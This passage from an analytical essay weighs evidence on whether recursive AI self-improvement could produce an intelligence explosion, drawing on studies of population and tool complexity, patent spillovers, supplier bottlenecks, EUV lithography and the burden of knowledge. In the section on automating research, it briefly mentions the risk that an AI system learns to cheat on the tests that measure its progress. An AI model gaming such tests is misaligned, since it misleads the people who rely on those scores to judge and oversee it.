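In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd looked for the same effect on Pacific islands. They compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten island groups around the time of early European contact. As the journalist Matt Ridley explains, they scored tools by the number of working parts. A stick for prying clams off a reef counted as 1, and a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools were more complicated.

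Laboratory experiments have given mixed results. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) gave groups of different sizes a simple technology and a complex one that took more steps to produce. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, cite this work in support of the Tasmanian model. But *Complexity and technological evolution* points out that the experiment tested whether groups could maintain a technology, not whether they would develop a more complex one.

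A later experiment with paper planes, *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, went against the model. Participants could learn from the planes of one, two or four earlier participants. Those who saw more planes had access to better designs, but over successive generations the planes flew farther only when people had a single example, and then they improved about as much as the planes of people working alone. The extra examples may have been too much for participants to keep in mind.

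### Does a larger population mean better tools?

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected both Henrich's model and his reading of Tasmania in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They said that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians later made things that were harder to make, including woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes. On this evidence, they had not lost their ability to maintain complex skills.

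The critics also objected that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents, not from the best expert. If they learn only from their parents, the link between population and skill disappears. Henrich and his co-authors replied that the link disappears only in that extreme case. If learners copied the best person a tenth of the time, for example, each skill would change a tenth as much as if they always did, but in the same direction.

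Vaesen and colleagues then counted eight studies that tested population size alongside other possible causes. Only two found that it mattered, and neither allowed for larger societies having more specialists. These were Kline and Boyd's study and *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, by a team that included Mark Collard, one of the critics. The second study found that across 40 farming and herding groups, population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent in their total number of parts. According to *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools better than population density does.

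Henrich and colleagues replied that the negative studies were based on the wrong population counts. Their theory concerns everyone who shares knowledge, and a small group may learn from many neighbours. Islands are a better test because the sea limits contact, which may be why Kline and Boyd found an effect. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test where nobody recorded who learned from whom. Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper.

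Chollet's argument doesn't depend on Tasmania, because both sides of that debate accept that people learn most of their skills from others. They disagree about how much the number of people matters. If Vaesen and colleagues are right, adding minds to a community won't reliably produce better technology, which would weaken the case for expecting rapid progress from a very large number of AI agents.

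### A society of people and machines

In their March 2026 article in *Science*, Evans and colleagues agree with Chollet that intelligence is social, but they still expect an intelligence explosion. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts for a system that could do more than he could, without understanding how the whole system served the economy. Language models take this further because they learn from the written record of many people's thinking, and AI agents can now copy themselves, divide up a problem and combine the results.

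Part of their evidence comes from their own research on DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers found that this reasoning resembled a debate among people with different points of view who question and check one another. When they encouraged this kind of debate, the models did better on hard problems. Models also began to debate more when training rewarded them only for accuracy.

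The finding supports the idea that argument improves reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that the next leap must involve society as a whole, because the debate took place inside one model. A company could run thousands of such debates in its own data centres. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to Chollet's emphasis on individual minds. He thought that if a hundred agents pursue a goal coherently, it matters little whether we call them one agent or many.

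Evans and colleagues also argue that no concentration of intelligence should regulate itself. That is a reason for involving people in oversight, but it doesn't show that AI agents would need human help to do research.

### Copies as colleagues

As Hall suggested, a single company could own a whole research community. Building one out of copies of the company's best system would answer part of Chollet's objection. Every human child has to learn from the beginning, as Yudkowsky pointed out, whereas a new copy starts with everything in the original's memory. Copies can also exchange long documents in seconds, and a company can save a copy that has learned something useful and run it again.

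Henrich's equation gives a rough idea of what such a community would gain and lose. Perfect copying makes L zero, so even a small group keeps its skills. Progress then depends on s(0.577 + ln N), so each extra copy helps less than the one before. Going from a thousand people to a million copies raises the bracketed term from about 7.5 to 14.4, which is less than double. If the copies' results vary only half as much as people's, that advantage disappears. The equation describes imitation rather than deliberate research, and copies could finish a round of learning in days where people need a generation. Even so, a million copies that all try the same thing would make much less progress than one might expect from their number.

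Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts this problem: the more agents a company uses, the more they repeat one another and the more effort it loses. A company could try to make its copies differ. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models human populations that develop separately and then combine what they know into new inventions. Developers could likewise train groups of copies on different material, keep them apart for a while and then let them exchange results. They could also give agents fixed roles, as Evans and colleagues suggest, like those of judges and lawyers in a court. But new roles alone may not remove the blind spots that copies share.

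People differ partly because they have done different things. One researcher has spent years using a difficult instrument, another has worked in a factory, and much of what they learned is missing from the text AI systems learn from. Copies of an AI system can't get this knowledge by talking to each other. They could learn a great deal on their own in programming and much of mathematics, where they can test ideas on a computer. In chemistry or chipmaking, they would need laboratories and factories to find out which ideas worked.

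## How much does progress in one field depend on others?

The objection to rapid self-improvement starts from the premise that advances in a field draw on other fields, tools and institutions. Nobody in the debate seriously denies this, but the strength of the objection depends on how large the effect is. If other fields account for a tenth of a field's progress, a self-improving system could almost ignore them, but it could not if they account for nine-tenths. Researchers have tried to measure the effect mainly with patents, because each patent belongs to a technical field and cites earlier patents.

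### Patents and the patents they cite

*Innovation network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) uses 1.8 million American patents to test whether inventors in a field patent more after inventors in neighbouring fields have patented a lot. An innovation network is a set of research fields and the spillovers between them, and a spillover is a gain in one field that makes research in another more productive. The economists counted how often patents in each field cited patents in every other field between 1975 and 1994, and how old the cited patents were. They combined these citation rates with the number of recent patents in the cited fields to predict the number of patents in each field from 1995 to 2004. The main test ignored citations within a field, because a field can keep growing for reasons unrelated to what its inventors learn.

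The predictions accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in how much 36 broad fields patented. Much of that reflects size, since big fields tend to stay big. The figure fell to 14 per cent after allowing for each field's usual size and for ups and downs common to all fields. Still, when the model predicted 10 per cent more patents than usual for a field, the field produced about 8 per cent more. Across 353 narrower fields, the same prediction went with an increase of only 3 to 4 per cent.

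Patenting rates in coatings and in nuclear and X-ray technology, for example, were similar from 1975 to 1984. Inventors of coatings drew heavily on a mixed group of chemical patents, which then grew quickly, while inventors of nuclear and X-ray equipment drew on electrical measurement and testing, which grew more slowly. In the decade after 1995, patenting grew twice as much in coatings as in nuclear and X-ray technology.

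Most citations stay within a field, and the rest go mainly to a few others. A field's ten most important neighbours helped predict its patents, but the next ten had no detectable effect, and neither did all the others combined. This narrows the objection's first premise. A system working on one field wouldn't have to wait for the whole of science, although each of its ten neighbours has ten neighbours of its own. The result disappears if all the computing and communications fields are left out, so it may be partly specific to computers in one period.

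Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, tried to predict growth in a field's patenting. This is harder than predicting the number of patents, because a field that produced many last year will probably produce many this year. They used almost ten million American patents from 1836 to 2017, in about 650 fields. A field's growth was correlated with that of the fields it cited, and the correlation disappeared when they randomly rewired the citation links. They then fitted a model to the data up to 2002, forecast the next 15 years, and compared these forecasts with ones based on each field's own history.

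When the model used the actual future growth of neighbouring fields, its average error was 28 percentage points smaller than that of the simpler forecasts, and it did better for 86 per cent of fields. Without any information about the future, its error was still about 20 points smaller, and it did better for 63 per cent of fields.

Neighbouring fields can grow together without helping each other. For example, a cheaper laser might speed up progress in both eye surgery and printing. Randomly rewiring the links between fields rules out causes that affect all fields equally, but not causes that affect only a few related ones.

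If the links are nevertheless real, the model shows roughly how much a field loses by accelerating alone. In the model, new knowledge comes from research effort and from the stocks of knowledge in a field and its neighbours. Pichler and colleagues estimate that when all these stocks grow by 1 per cent, a field finds new knowledge 0.85 to 0.94 per cent faster. We can use 0.93, their figure for growth over five years, and assume that a field gets half its knowledge from itself. If research effort then starts growing faster in that field alone, and its neighbours keep growing at the same rate, the field's long-run growth rises. The same change in every field would raise that field's growth more than seven times as much.

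So a field that accelerates alone still progresses faster, but it misses most of the possible gain. The model can't show a hard bottleneck, because Pichler and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. This means that more knowledge in one field can always make up for less in another.

Some fields form loops in which each field builds on another in the loop. *Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) compares patenting in these fields with patenting in other fields. Fields in loops produced about twice as many patents as other fields at the start of the study period, and ten times as many by 2011. The loops may have caused this difference, but a field with more patents also has more chances to be cited, so the patenting may have created the loops.

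Inventors draw on both science and other inventions. In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced citations between 4.8 million American patents and 32 million research articles. A patent that cites an article is one step from science, a patent that cites that one is two steps away, and so on. They found that 61 per cent of patents lead back to an article and that 80 per cent of articles with any citations lead forward to a patent, typically in two to four steps.

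A chain like this shows a connection, but the inventor might have managed without the article. Patent citations also mainly mark out what an invention legally covers, so they are a patchy record of who learned what from whom. They leave out, for example, anything an engineer learned on a factory visit.

### When suppliers fall behind

Patent counts don't show whether anything became better or cheaper. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) looked instead at productivity growth, which is the growth in output left after subtracting the growth in labour, machinery, energy and materials. They suspected that an industry suffers when some of its suppliers improve much faster than others. Better software and sensors, for example, do less for an electric car if its battery hasn't improved.

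They tested this on 462 American manufacturing industries in five-year periods from 1977 to 2007. For each industry, they calculated its suppliers' average productivity growth and the variance, which measures how unevenly that growth was spread. Their basic estimate is:

industry's growth = 0.81 × suppliers' average growth − 0.74 × variance of suppliers' growth + other terms

Suppose an industry buys equally from two suppliers. If both become 10 per cent more productive, they add 8.1 percentage points to the industry's growth. If one improves by 20 per cent and the other not at all, the average improvement is the same, but the variance is 0.01, which reduces that contribution by about 0.7 points. In the data, doubling the variance is associated with about 0.9 points less growth, which is large given that the average industry's productivity grew by only 1.8 points in five years.

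Computers and semiconductors pulled far ahead of other industries during this period, while pharmaceuticals, basic chemicals and turbine generators lagged. Makers of surgical instruments, gas engines and industrial valves were among those whose suppliers progressed most unevenly. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if this unevenness had stayed at its 1977 to 1987 level.

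An industry and its suppliers might also rise and fall together because the same events affect both. The economists checked this by using productivity growth in France, Germany and Britain to isolate the part of American suppliers' growth that came from technology advancing in several countries. The estimated penalty for unevenness hardly changed.

The economists John Fernald and Eugenio Piga were not convinced that uneven progress among suppliers harms growth. Their *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* (2023) points out that the productivity figures used in "Bottlenecks" look very different from those in other datasets. When they repeated the analysis with better data on broader industries, unevenness was, if anything, good for growth. They called the harm "an intriguing conjecture", not a proven fact.

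Broader industry categories could hide the effect, because a leading industry and a lagging one cancel out when statisticians combine them. *Bottlenecks* also reports the same pattern in patents, with a field patenting less when the fields it cites are growing unevenly. The patent data don't depend on the disputed figures. Still, the industry result changes sign in better data, so it is weak evidence about what AI can do.

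The equation would be a poor guide to an intelligence explosion even if the estimates were right. Suppose one of the two suppliers keeps improving while the other stands still. The equation implies that further improvement starts to harm the customer at some point after the first supplier's productivity has more than doubled. That makes no sense, since the customer could ignore the improvement, and in the economists' own theory a better input always helps. The equation describes the moderate differences found among real industries, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if AI software became a thousand times better while the chips stayed the same.

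The economists expect "a rapid takeoff in aggregate productivity" if lagging industries catch up, according to Chicago Booth's *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*, though they admit the prediction may be rash. By this reasoning, AI would help most in the industries where progress has been slowest, such as drugs and chemicals, if it can help there at all.

### Why interlinked designs improve slowly

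Parts of a single product depend on one another too. A more powerful engine may need a new gearbox, stronger brakes and a larger radiator. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a simple model of how these dependencies slow progress.

In the model, each part of a product has a cost. An engineer picks a part at random and tries a new version, which changes the cost of that part and of every part tied to it. If d parts change together, the engineer keeps the new version only if the total cost of those d parts has fallen. After many attempts, the cost of the whole product follows a simple rule:

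cost is proportional to (number of attempts)^(−1/(g × d))

The number g measures how hard a single part is to improve. With g = 1, a new version is equally likely to have any cost between zero and some maximum. Once a part that can be changed on its own costs a tenth of the maximum, only one new version in ten will be cheaper. When four parts change together, all four new costs have to be low, so each tenfold cut in their combined cost makes the next attempt 10,000 times less likely to succeed.

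| Parts that change together (d), with g = 1 | Cost after ten times as many attempts | Attempts needed to cut cost to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 32% | 100 times as many |
| 3 | 46% | 1,000 times as many |
| 4 | 56% | 10,000 times as many |

In many industries, costs fall by about 20 per cent each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. If production is a fair stand-in for attempts, g × d is about 3 in these industries. The number of parts makes no difference in the long run, so a product with a thousand loosely connected parts can improve faster than one with ten tightly connected parts.

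In real products, some parts have more connections than others. An engineer can improve a part by starting with it or with another part that affects it, and the easier route matters most. Eventually, the part that is hardest to improve, even by its easiest route, accounts for most of the product's cost and holds back the whole product. Progress then comes in large jumps with long waits between them.

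If quality is 1 divided by cost, g × d replaces β in the growth law for self-improvement, where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the number of attempts also rises in proportion to quality, as it might for AI software that does its own research, then b, the drag on growth, equals g × d − 1. With g = 1 and independent parts (d = 1), b is zero and growth is exponential. If four parts change together instead (d = 4), b is 3 and growth fades quickly.

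Ho and Whitfill's average estimate of β for AI software was 1.01. In this model, that would mean researchers either can improve the parts of an AI system almost independently or search for improvements much better than at random. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the parts of AI software have so far depended on each other less than those of most manufactured products.

McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers in their model know nothing about science or earlier attempts, and that an intelligent designer should do better. Designers can also cut connections between parts, which should speed up progress according to the model. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) adds that models of this kind leave out the exchange between science and technology. A more capable AI might therefore lower both g and d. McNerney and colleagues proposed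 testing their rule by comparing engineers' charts of real designs with the history of each product's cost, but didn't carry out the test.

### How long extreme ultraviolet lithography took

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive material. Light with a shorter wavelength prints smaller features. Chipmakers now make the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

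The Dutch company ASML builds the machines, with mirrors from ZEISS and lasers from TRUMPF, both German companies. According to TRUMPF's *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, 50,000 droplets of tin fall through a vacuum chamber in the machine every second. A laser pulse turns each droplet into plasma, a hot gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. Mirrors direct the light onto the wafer.

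According to *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a history published by the optics society SPIE, engineers chose a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres because the available mirrors reflected it best. So specialists in light sources had to find a way to produce light at that wavelength.

ASML's *Making EUV* traces the European work to 1990, when Fred Bijkerk, an optics professor, became the first person in the Netherlands to project images with EUV light. ASML started its own programme in 1997. A year later it formed a consortium with ZEISS and Oxford Instruments, which supplied a light source. It also worked with research institutes and Germany's national measurement laboratory. The group then began working with an American consortium.

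The light source caused the longest delay. Researchers tried water, but it gave too little energy, so they moved to tin. By the mid-2000s they had working tin sources driven by carbon dioxide lasers, but for several years the output stayed at a few watts. In 2013 the Californian company Cymer reported more than 10 watts, still far below what a factory needed, after its engineers learned to hit each tin droplet with a weaker pulse before the main one. ASML bought Cymer that year and put more money into the work.

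| Stage | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| From the first Dutch images to ASML's own programme | 1990–1997 | 7 years |
| From ASML's programme to a prototype at a chipmaker | 1997–2010 | 13 years |
| From the first laser-driven tin sources to more than 10 watts | mid-2000s–2013 | about 8 years |
| From the prototype at a chipmaker to use in production | 2010–2018 | about 8 years |

Some of these stages overlapped. ASML was shipping prototypes while Cymer's engineers were still trying to make the light brighter. In 2006, a demonstration machine took 23 hours to print one wafer. By 2022, a machine could print 200 wafers an hour, which is about 4,600 times as fast. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, the company spent more than €6 billion on research over 17 years.

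The parts also affected one another, much as in McNerney's model. The tin that produced the light could spray onto the laser's optics, so engineers added a flow of hydrogen to keep the tin off them. Other companies had to develop new photoresists and more precise ways of etching the wafers, as Semiconductor Engineering's *The Evolution Of EUV* notes.

EUV is an extreme case, and people tell its story because it was so difficult. The dates also don't show how fast the work could have gone, since an earlier start or more money might have shortened the seven years between Bijkerk's images and ASML's programme. But the order of the steps would have been harder to change, because nobody could properly test a photoresist for mass production without a bright enough light.

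### Knowledge to read and advances to wait for

The objection's first premise covers two kinds of dependence between fields. A field may need knowledge that already exists in another field, which its researchers can read, or it may need an advance that nobody has made yet, which they have to wait for. If research in all related fields stopped tonight, a field that needed only existing knowledge might continue to progress for years, while one that needed new advances would soon stall.

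Learning existing knowledge from other fields is a much smaller obstacle for a self-improving AI than for people. It could read more than any person, though it would miss whatever people had never written down. It would still have to wait for advances that other fields hadn't made yet, unless it could make them itself or find a way to do without them.

Most of the patent research can't separate dependence on existing knowledge from dependence on new progress in other fields. Citations refer to earlier work, so Ahmadpoor and Jones measured only links to existing knowledge. *Innovation network* made its predictions from patents between one and ten years old, and describes what it measured as dependence on existing knowledge. It also infers that if research slows in one period, the effects will reach other fields years later. That makes rapid AI self-improvement more plausible, because a system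 would have some years of other people's results to work through before it needed new ones.

Pichler and colleagues seem to come closer, since their forecasts improved when they knew how fast a field's neighbours were going to grow. But the neighbours' growth also reflects shared causes, such as the cheaper laser. The researchers also fitted their model assuming that every field grows at a steady rate. The stock of knowledge and the flow of new patents then grow equally fast, so we can't tell from the data which of them matters.

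Among the statistical studies, *Bottlenecks* has the best test. An industry grew more slowly when its suppliers progressed unevenly in the same five years. Unevenness in the following five years made no difference, and allowing for unevenness in the previous five years hardly changed the result. One would expect this if industries were waiting for their suppliers' latest advances.

A customer could, though, read about an advance and use it within the same five-year period. Another limitation is that the economists' theory is about how good the inputs are, but their data show only how much the inputs improved. A supplier whose product was already good enough and improved little would therefore count as a laggard. The findings also rest on the data that Fernald and Piga distrust.

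The history of EUV shows the difference more clearly than the statistics do. ASML's Hans Meiling told Semiconductor Engineering that anyone can look up how efficiently tin produces the light. The engineers also didn't have to invent the carbon dioxide laser, which already cut steel in factories. But when ASML shipped its first prototype to a chipmaker in 2010, nobody had yet made the light bright enough for a factory, so the engineers couldn't look up how to do it.

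## Can one system master the fields that people divide among specialists?

The engineers who built EUV machines specialised in lasers, mirrors or photoresists partly because nobody had time to master all three. That limit comes from how people learn, and an AI system may not share it. If one system could master every field a project needs, it could do without some of the cooperation between specialists that the objection treats as unavoidable.

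### The burden of knowledge

Inventors have to learn what others already know before they can add to it, and each generation has more to learn. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2008). People can respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, but narrow specialists need teammates. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor, and Stan Mazor helped him develop it. Neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

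Jones looked for these responses in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and the age at which inventors first patented rose by about 0.66 years per decade. To measure specialisation, Jones counted how often people who patented alone changed field from one patent to the next. The chance of changing field fell by about 6 per cent per decade.

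The figures on age are the least certain. Jones found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors by searching a public website, but he could do this only for people whose patents gave a postcode, most of whom had worked independently at some point.

If the burden of knowledge explains these trends, fields with more to learn should have larger teams. Jones estimated the knowledge behind each patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents that those cited, and so on. Patents with higher counts had larger teams, and their inventors changed field less often. Drug patents had an average of 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet inventors first patented at about 29 in almost every field.

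Jones explains the similar ages by assuming that people would avoid a field that took longer to learn but paid no better. Everyone therefore studies for about the same time, and people in deeper fields learn a smaller share of their field. In his model, an inventor who learns a quarter of the knowledge behind a product needs three teammates. If the amount of knowledge doubles and people study no longer, the team grows from four to eight.

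Jones accepts that each of these trends could have another cause, such as cheaper travel and communication, which might have made teams larger. But if the amount to learn had stayed the same, longer study should have made inventors broader, and they became narrower instead. *Against the burden of knowledge* disputes that the burden makes ideas harder to find. It suggests that new ideas may face more obstacles before they become products, or that scientific institutions may waste the extra money they receive. Neither explains why inventors specialise more, so the burden could be real even if it has little to do with slow economic growth.

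### More combinations than anyone can try

Specialisation also limits which ideas people can combine. Thomas Edison said he arrived at electric lighting for homes by combining his light bulb with the idea of a gas distribution network. Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) builds a theory of economic growth on this kind of invention. He compared it to an agricultural station crossing existing plants to breed better ones, which it can then cross again.

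The number of possible pairs rises much faster than the number of ideas. With n ideas there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 ideas give 45 pairs and 1,000 give 499,500. If a fixed share of the new pairs always led to new ideas, growth would eventually explode. In an example from *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, the number of ideas grows roughly exponentially for five periods. From the sixth period on, each new batch is far larger than all the earlier ideas combined.

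Weitzman's main point is that something else stops this from happening. People can think of far more combinations than they can turn into anything usable. Suppose a research community starts with 100 ideas, can develop and test 50 pairs a year, and finds that one in ten works:

| Year | Ideas | Possible pairs | Pairs nobody has tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| After 1 year | 105 | 5,460 | 5,410 |
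| After 10 years | 150 | 11,175 | 10,675 |
| After 20 years | 200 | 19,900 | 18,900 |

The community gains five ideas a year, no matter how many pairs are waiting to be tested. An AI system that only suggested more pairs would add to the backlog. A system that could tell which pairs were promising would help a great deal, but if the community still tested 50 pairs a year, it could gain at most 50 ideas a year, ten times as many as now. Gaining more would require more tests. Testing capacity limits any system, though much less in mathematics than in medicine.

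Even unlimited testing might not cause an explosion. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2021), Charles Jones considers combinations of any number of ingredients. Ten ingredients give 1,024 combinations, and 20 give about a million. Growth depends on the quality of the best one. If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which outstanding combinations are very rare, the best of N combinations has an average quality of about 0.577 + ln N, as in Henrich's equation for learners. Going from ten ingredients to 20 therefore makes the best combination only about twice as good. Jones shows that for standard distributions of this kind, growth is ordinary and exponential even when the number of combinations explodes. If outstanding combinations were more common than he assumes, growth could be faster.

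### A system that has read everything

In his work on patents, Benjamin Jones mentioned two ways the burden of knowledge might get lighter. A scientific revolution might simplify a subject, or people might find faster ways to pass on what they know. He thought human physiology probably limited how fast people could pass on knowledge, because everyone is born knowing almost nothing and learns slowly. An AI developer can avoid that limit by training one system on the writing of every field and then copying the system.

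*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) suggests that AI's ability to combine knowledge from many fields may be an essential advantage. Jones returned to this in a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), where he described research showing that the further scientists and inventors move from their earlier work, the less likely they are to produce something with a large impact. This penalty has grown since the 1970s, as one would expect if there is more to learn in each new field.

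Jones compares research to a long corridor of closed doors. Each expert knows one short stretch and tries the doors nearby, whereas an AI system has read about the whole corridor. His example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that learned from known stable materials and then proposed about ten times as many new ones. But like Weitzman, he also says that a discovery is often only the beginning, because somebody still has to make the material and find a use for it.

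How much AI speeds up a field therefore depends on what share of the work it can do. Jones expects that a superintelligent system could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, but much less in drug development or particle physics, which depend heavily on experiments.

Escaping the burden of knowledge could still make a large difference to a self-improving system. Jones found that the burden affects economic growth in much the same way as a shortage of good ideas, so in the growth law it would be part of β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's average β of 1.01 comes from research by people. If the burden accounted for a fifth of that, a system that escaped it would have a β of about 0.81. With λ still at 1.40, each doubling of software quality would take 66 per cent as long as the one before, instead of 76 per cent. Nobody has measured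 the burden's actual share of β, which may be small because modern AI research is a young field and people can still reach its frontier fairly quickly.

### Does better AI research improve everything else?

A system that has read about every field may still be good at only some of them. The objection's second premise is that a self-improving system gets better at only some of the things its progress depends on. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) accepts that today's systems are worse than people at most kinds of work. He says that OpenAI's GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his videos. But he argues that it does basically everything far better than GPT-3 did. He expects systems that are good at AI research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he thinks this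 will make AI as broadly capable as people are.

His main reason is that methods for learning carry over from one field to another. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other things.

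These examples are good evidence that progress in AI research carries over to other fields, but weaker evidence that it is enough by itself. Somebody has to train a transformer on images before it can generate them, however good it is at translation. The ability to learn carried over, but a system still needs something to learn from in each new field. GPT-6 also had more computing power and data than GPT-3, so comparing the two doesn't show what better research would have achieved by itself.

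Patel also argues that AI research suits automation because researchers can measure progress, for example by checking how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, replied that much of the work is turning a vague goal into a test that a system won't learn to cheat on. Patel suggested broad tests, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

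Those tests would reward the general ability to learn that his argument depends on. But, as with AlphaGo Zero, success at a game would not show that a system could run a chip factory. Patel makes a separate claim about training data, which is an input to research. He thinks that researchers who are experts only in machine learning can make most of the necessary improvements to it.

Wu's criticism applies to any system that improves by raising a score, however capable, because somebody or something has to choose the score. But GPT-6's trouble with video editing may be a fault only of present systems. If Patel is right, premise 2 is mostly wrong about skills that a system can practise on a computer. It remains true of equipment and measurements, since better AI research doesn't produce those directly.

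### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Some knowledge is missing from the written record. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, and described the results in *The TEA Set* (1974). No laboratory built a working laser from written instructions alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one. Those people couldn't always say which details mattered, so they couldn't have written complete instructions.

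Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pass on by practice and never fully write down. Chipmaking and much laboratory work probably depend on a good deal of it. A system trained on every published description of Collins's laser would have started roughly where the unsuccessful laboratories did. It might have worked out some of the missing details from physics, but it would have needed to build a laser to check them.

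This limit applies to any system that learns only from text, and greater intelligence would only partly remove it. It doesn't apply in the same way to a system that can watch technicians, question them and operate equipment. Such a system would have to spend time practising, as people do, but its developers could then copy the skill to other systems with similar equipment.

Scientists also rely on judgement when they have little data. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast biology, which has large collections of data, with physics, where the anomalies that might lead to a new theory are rare. They treat human judgement as indispensable for tasks such as explaining a few puzzling observations. That may be true of present systems, but it doesn't show that people will always be better at these tasks. The shortage of observations is a more lasting problem, since a better system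 would face it too until somebody collected more.

### When cheaper research encourages smaller steps

Even if AI makes it easier to combine distant fields, companies may choose not to. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents an economic model in which more automation can eventually slow the growth of knowledge. The slowdown comes from competition between firms, not from the AI getting worse at research.

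Each firm tries to combine ideas and chooses how distant they are from each other. Combining distant ideas succeeds less often but adds more to knowledge when it works. A successful firm gets a monopoly that lasts until the next discovery. Raising the share of research tasks that AI does has two effects. It helps firms combine distant ideas more than close ones, so they attempt more distant combinations. It also makes research cheaper and faster for their rivals, so each monopoly ends sooner.

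The second effect hurts bold firms most, because the economists assume that a bold discovery gives others more opportunities to follow up. A firm that connects two distant fields therefore attracts the rivals who will replace it. Beyond a certain level of automation, this threat can outweigh the advantage of easier combinations, and firms go back to smaller steps.

Smaller steps don't necessarily slow growth, because firms also make discoveries more often. In a year, ten discoveries that each add 10 per cent to knowledge multiply it by 2.59. Twelve discoveries of 9 per cent each multiply it by 2.81, but 15 of 6 per cent each multiply it by only 2.40.

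In the main simulation, firms are boldest when AI does about 80 per cent of the tasks, and growth keeps rising beyond that point. Growth slows only in a second simulation, in which bold discoveries are worth more and attract rivals more strongly. There, firms are boldest when AI does about 25 per cent of the tasks, and growth is fastest at about 70 per cent. Solving the model's equations for this case shows that growth with full automation is about 6 per cent below its peak but still more than seven times as fast as with no automation.

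The return to smaller steps also depends on the assumption that bold discoveries create extra opportunities for rivals. Bazzichi and colleagues show that without it, firms would never become more cautious as automation increased. They also describe models by the economist Joshua Gans that reach the opposite result. In his models, weak or moderate AI encourages small steps, and only highly capable AI leads scientists to explore.

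The competitive pressure could arise with any AI, however capable, if many firms could use it and each feared losing its monopoly. It would matter less to a company that ran a large research programme itself, because its own AI agents could follow up each discovery. The model is therefore a reason to doubt that a market would make the best use of AI's breadth, but it is little evidence about whether one system could master many fields.

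### Do scientists who use AI study fewer topics?

Some evidence suggests that AI has drawn scientists towards a narrower range of subjects. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI, and checked its classifications against those of human experts. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

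Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. More productive scientists may be more likely to take up AI. The researchers still found an advantage when they compared people whose early careers were similar, but this comparison can't rule out differences in ambition or funding.

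To measure the range of topics, the researchers used a program that places each paper in a mathematical space, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then compared how widely samples of papers that used AI and papers that didn't were spread. The papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 smaller fields. Scientists also engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less in research that used AI.

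A difference of 4.63 per cent is small compared with the difference in output. It is also a difference between two groups of papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would have without AI. Papers that used AI were a tiny share of the total, and scientists could have written them in addition to more varied work. The risk that science will cover fewer topics is greater if research that uses AI replaces other research, which becomes more likely as more scientists use AI.

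Hao and colleagues found that the amount of available data strongly influenced where scientists used AI, while funding and the earlier impact of a topic made almost no difference. This fits the methods in their sample, since many were older techniques that need a lot of examples from the subject being studied. Their early results for language models are similar but cover only a few years. The narrowing is therefore mainly evidence about past and present tools. A future system that could choose and run its own experiments might work on topics where data are scarce, though it would have to wait for the experiments to finish.

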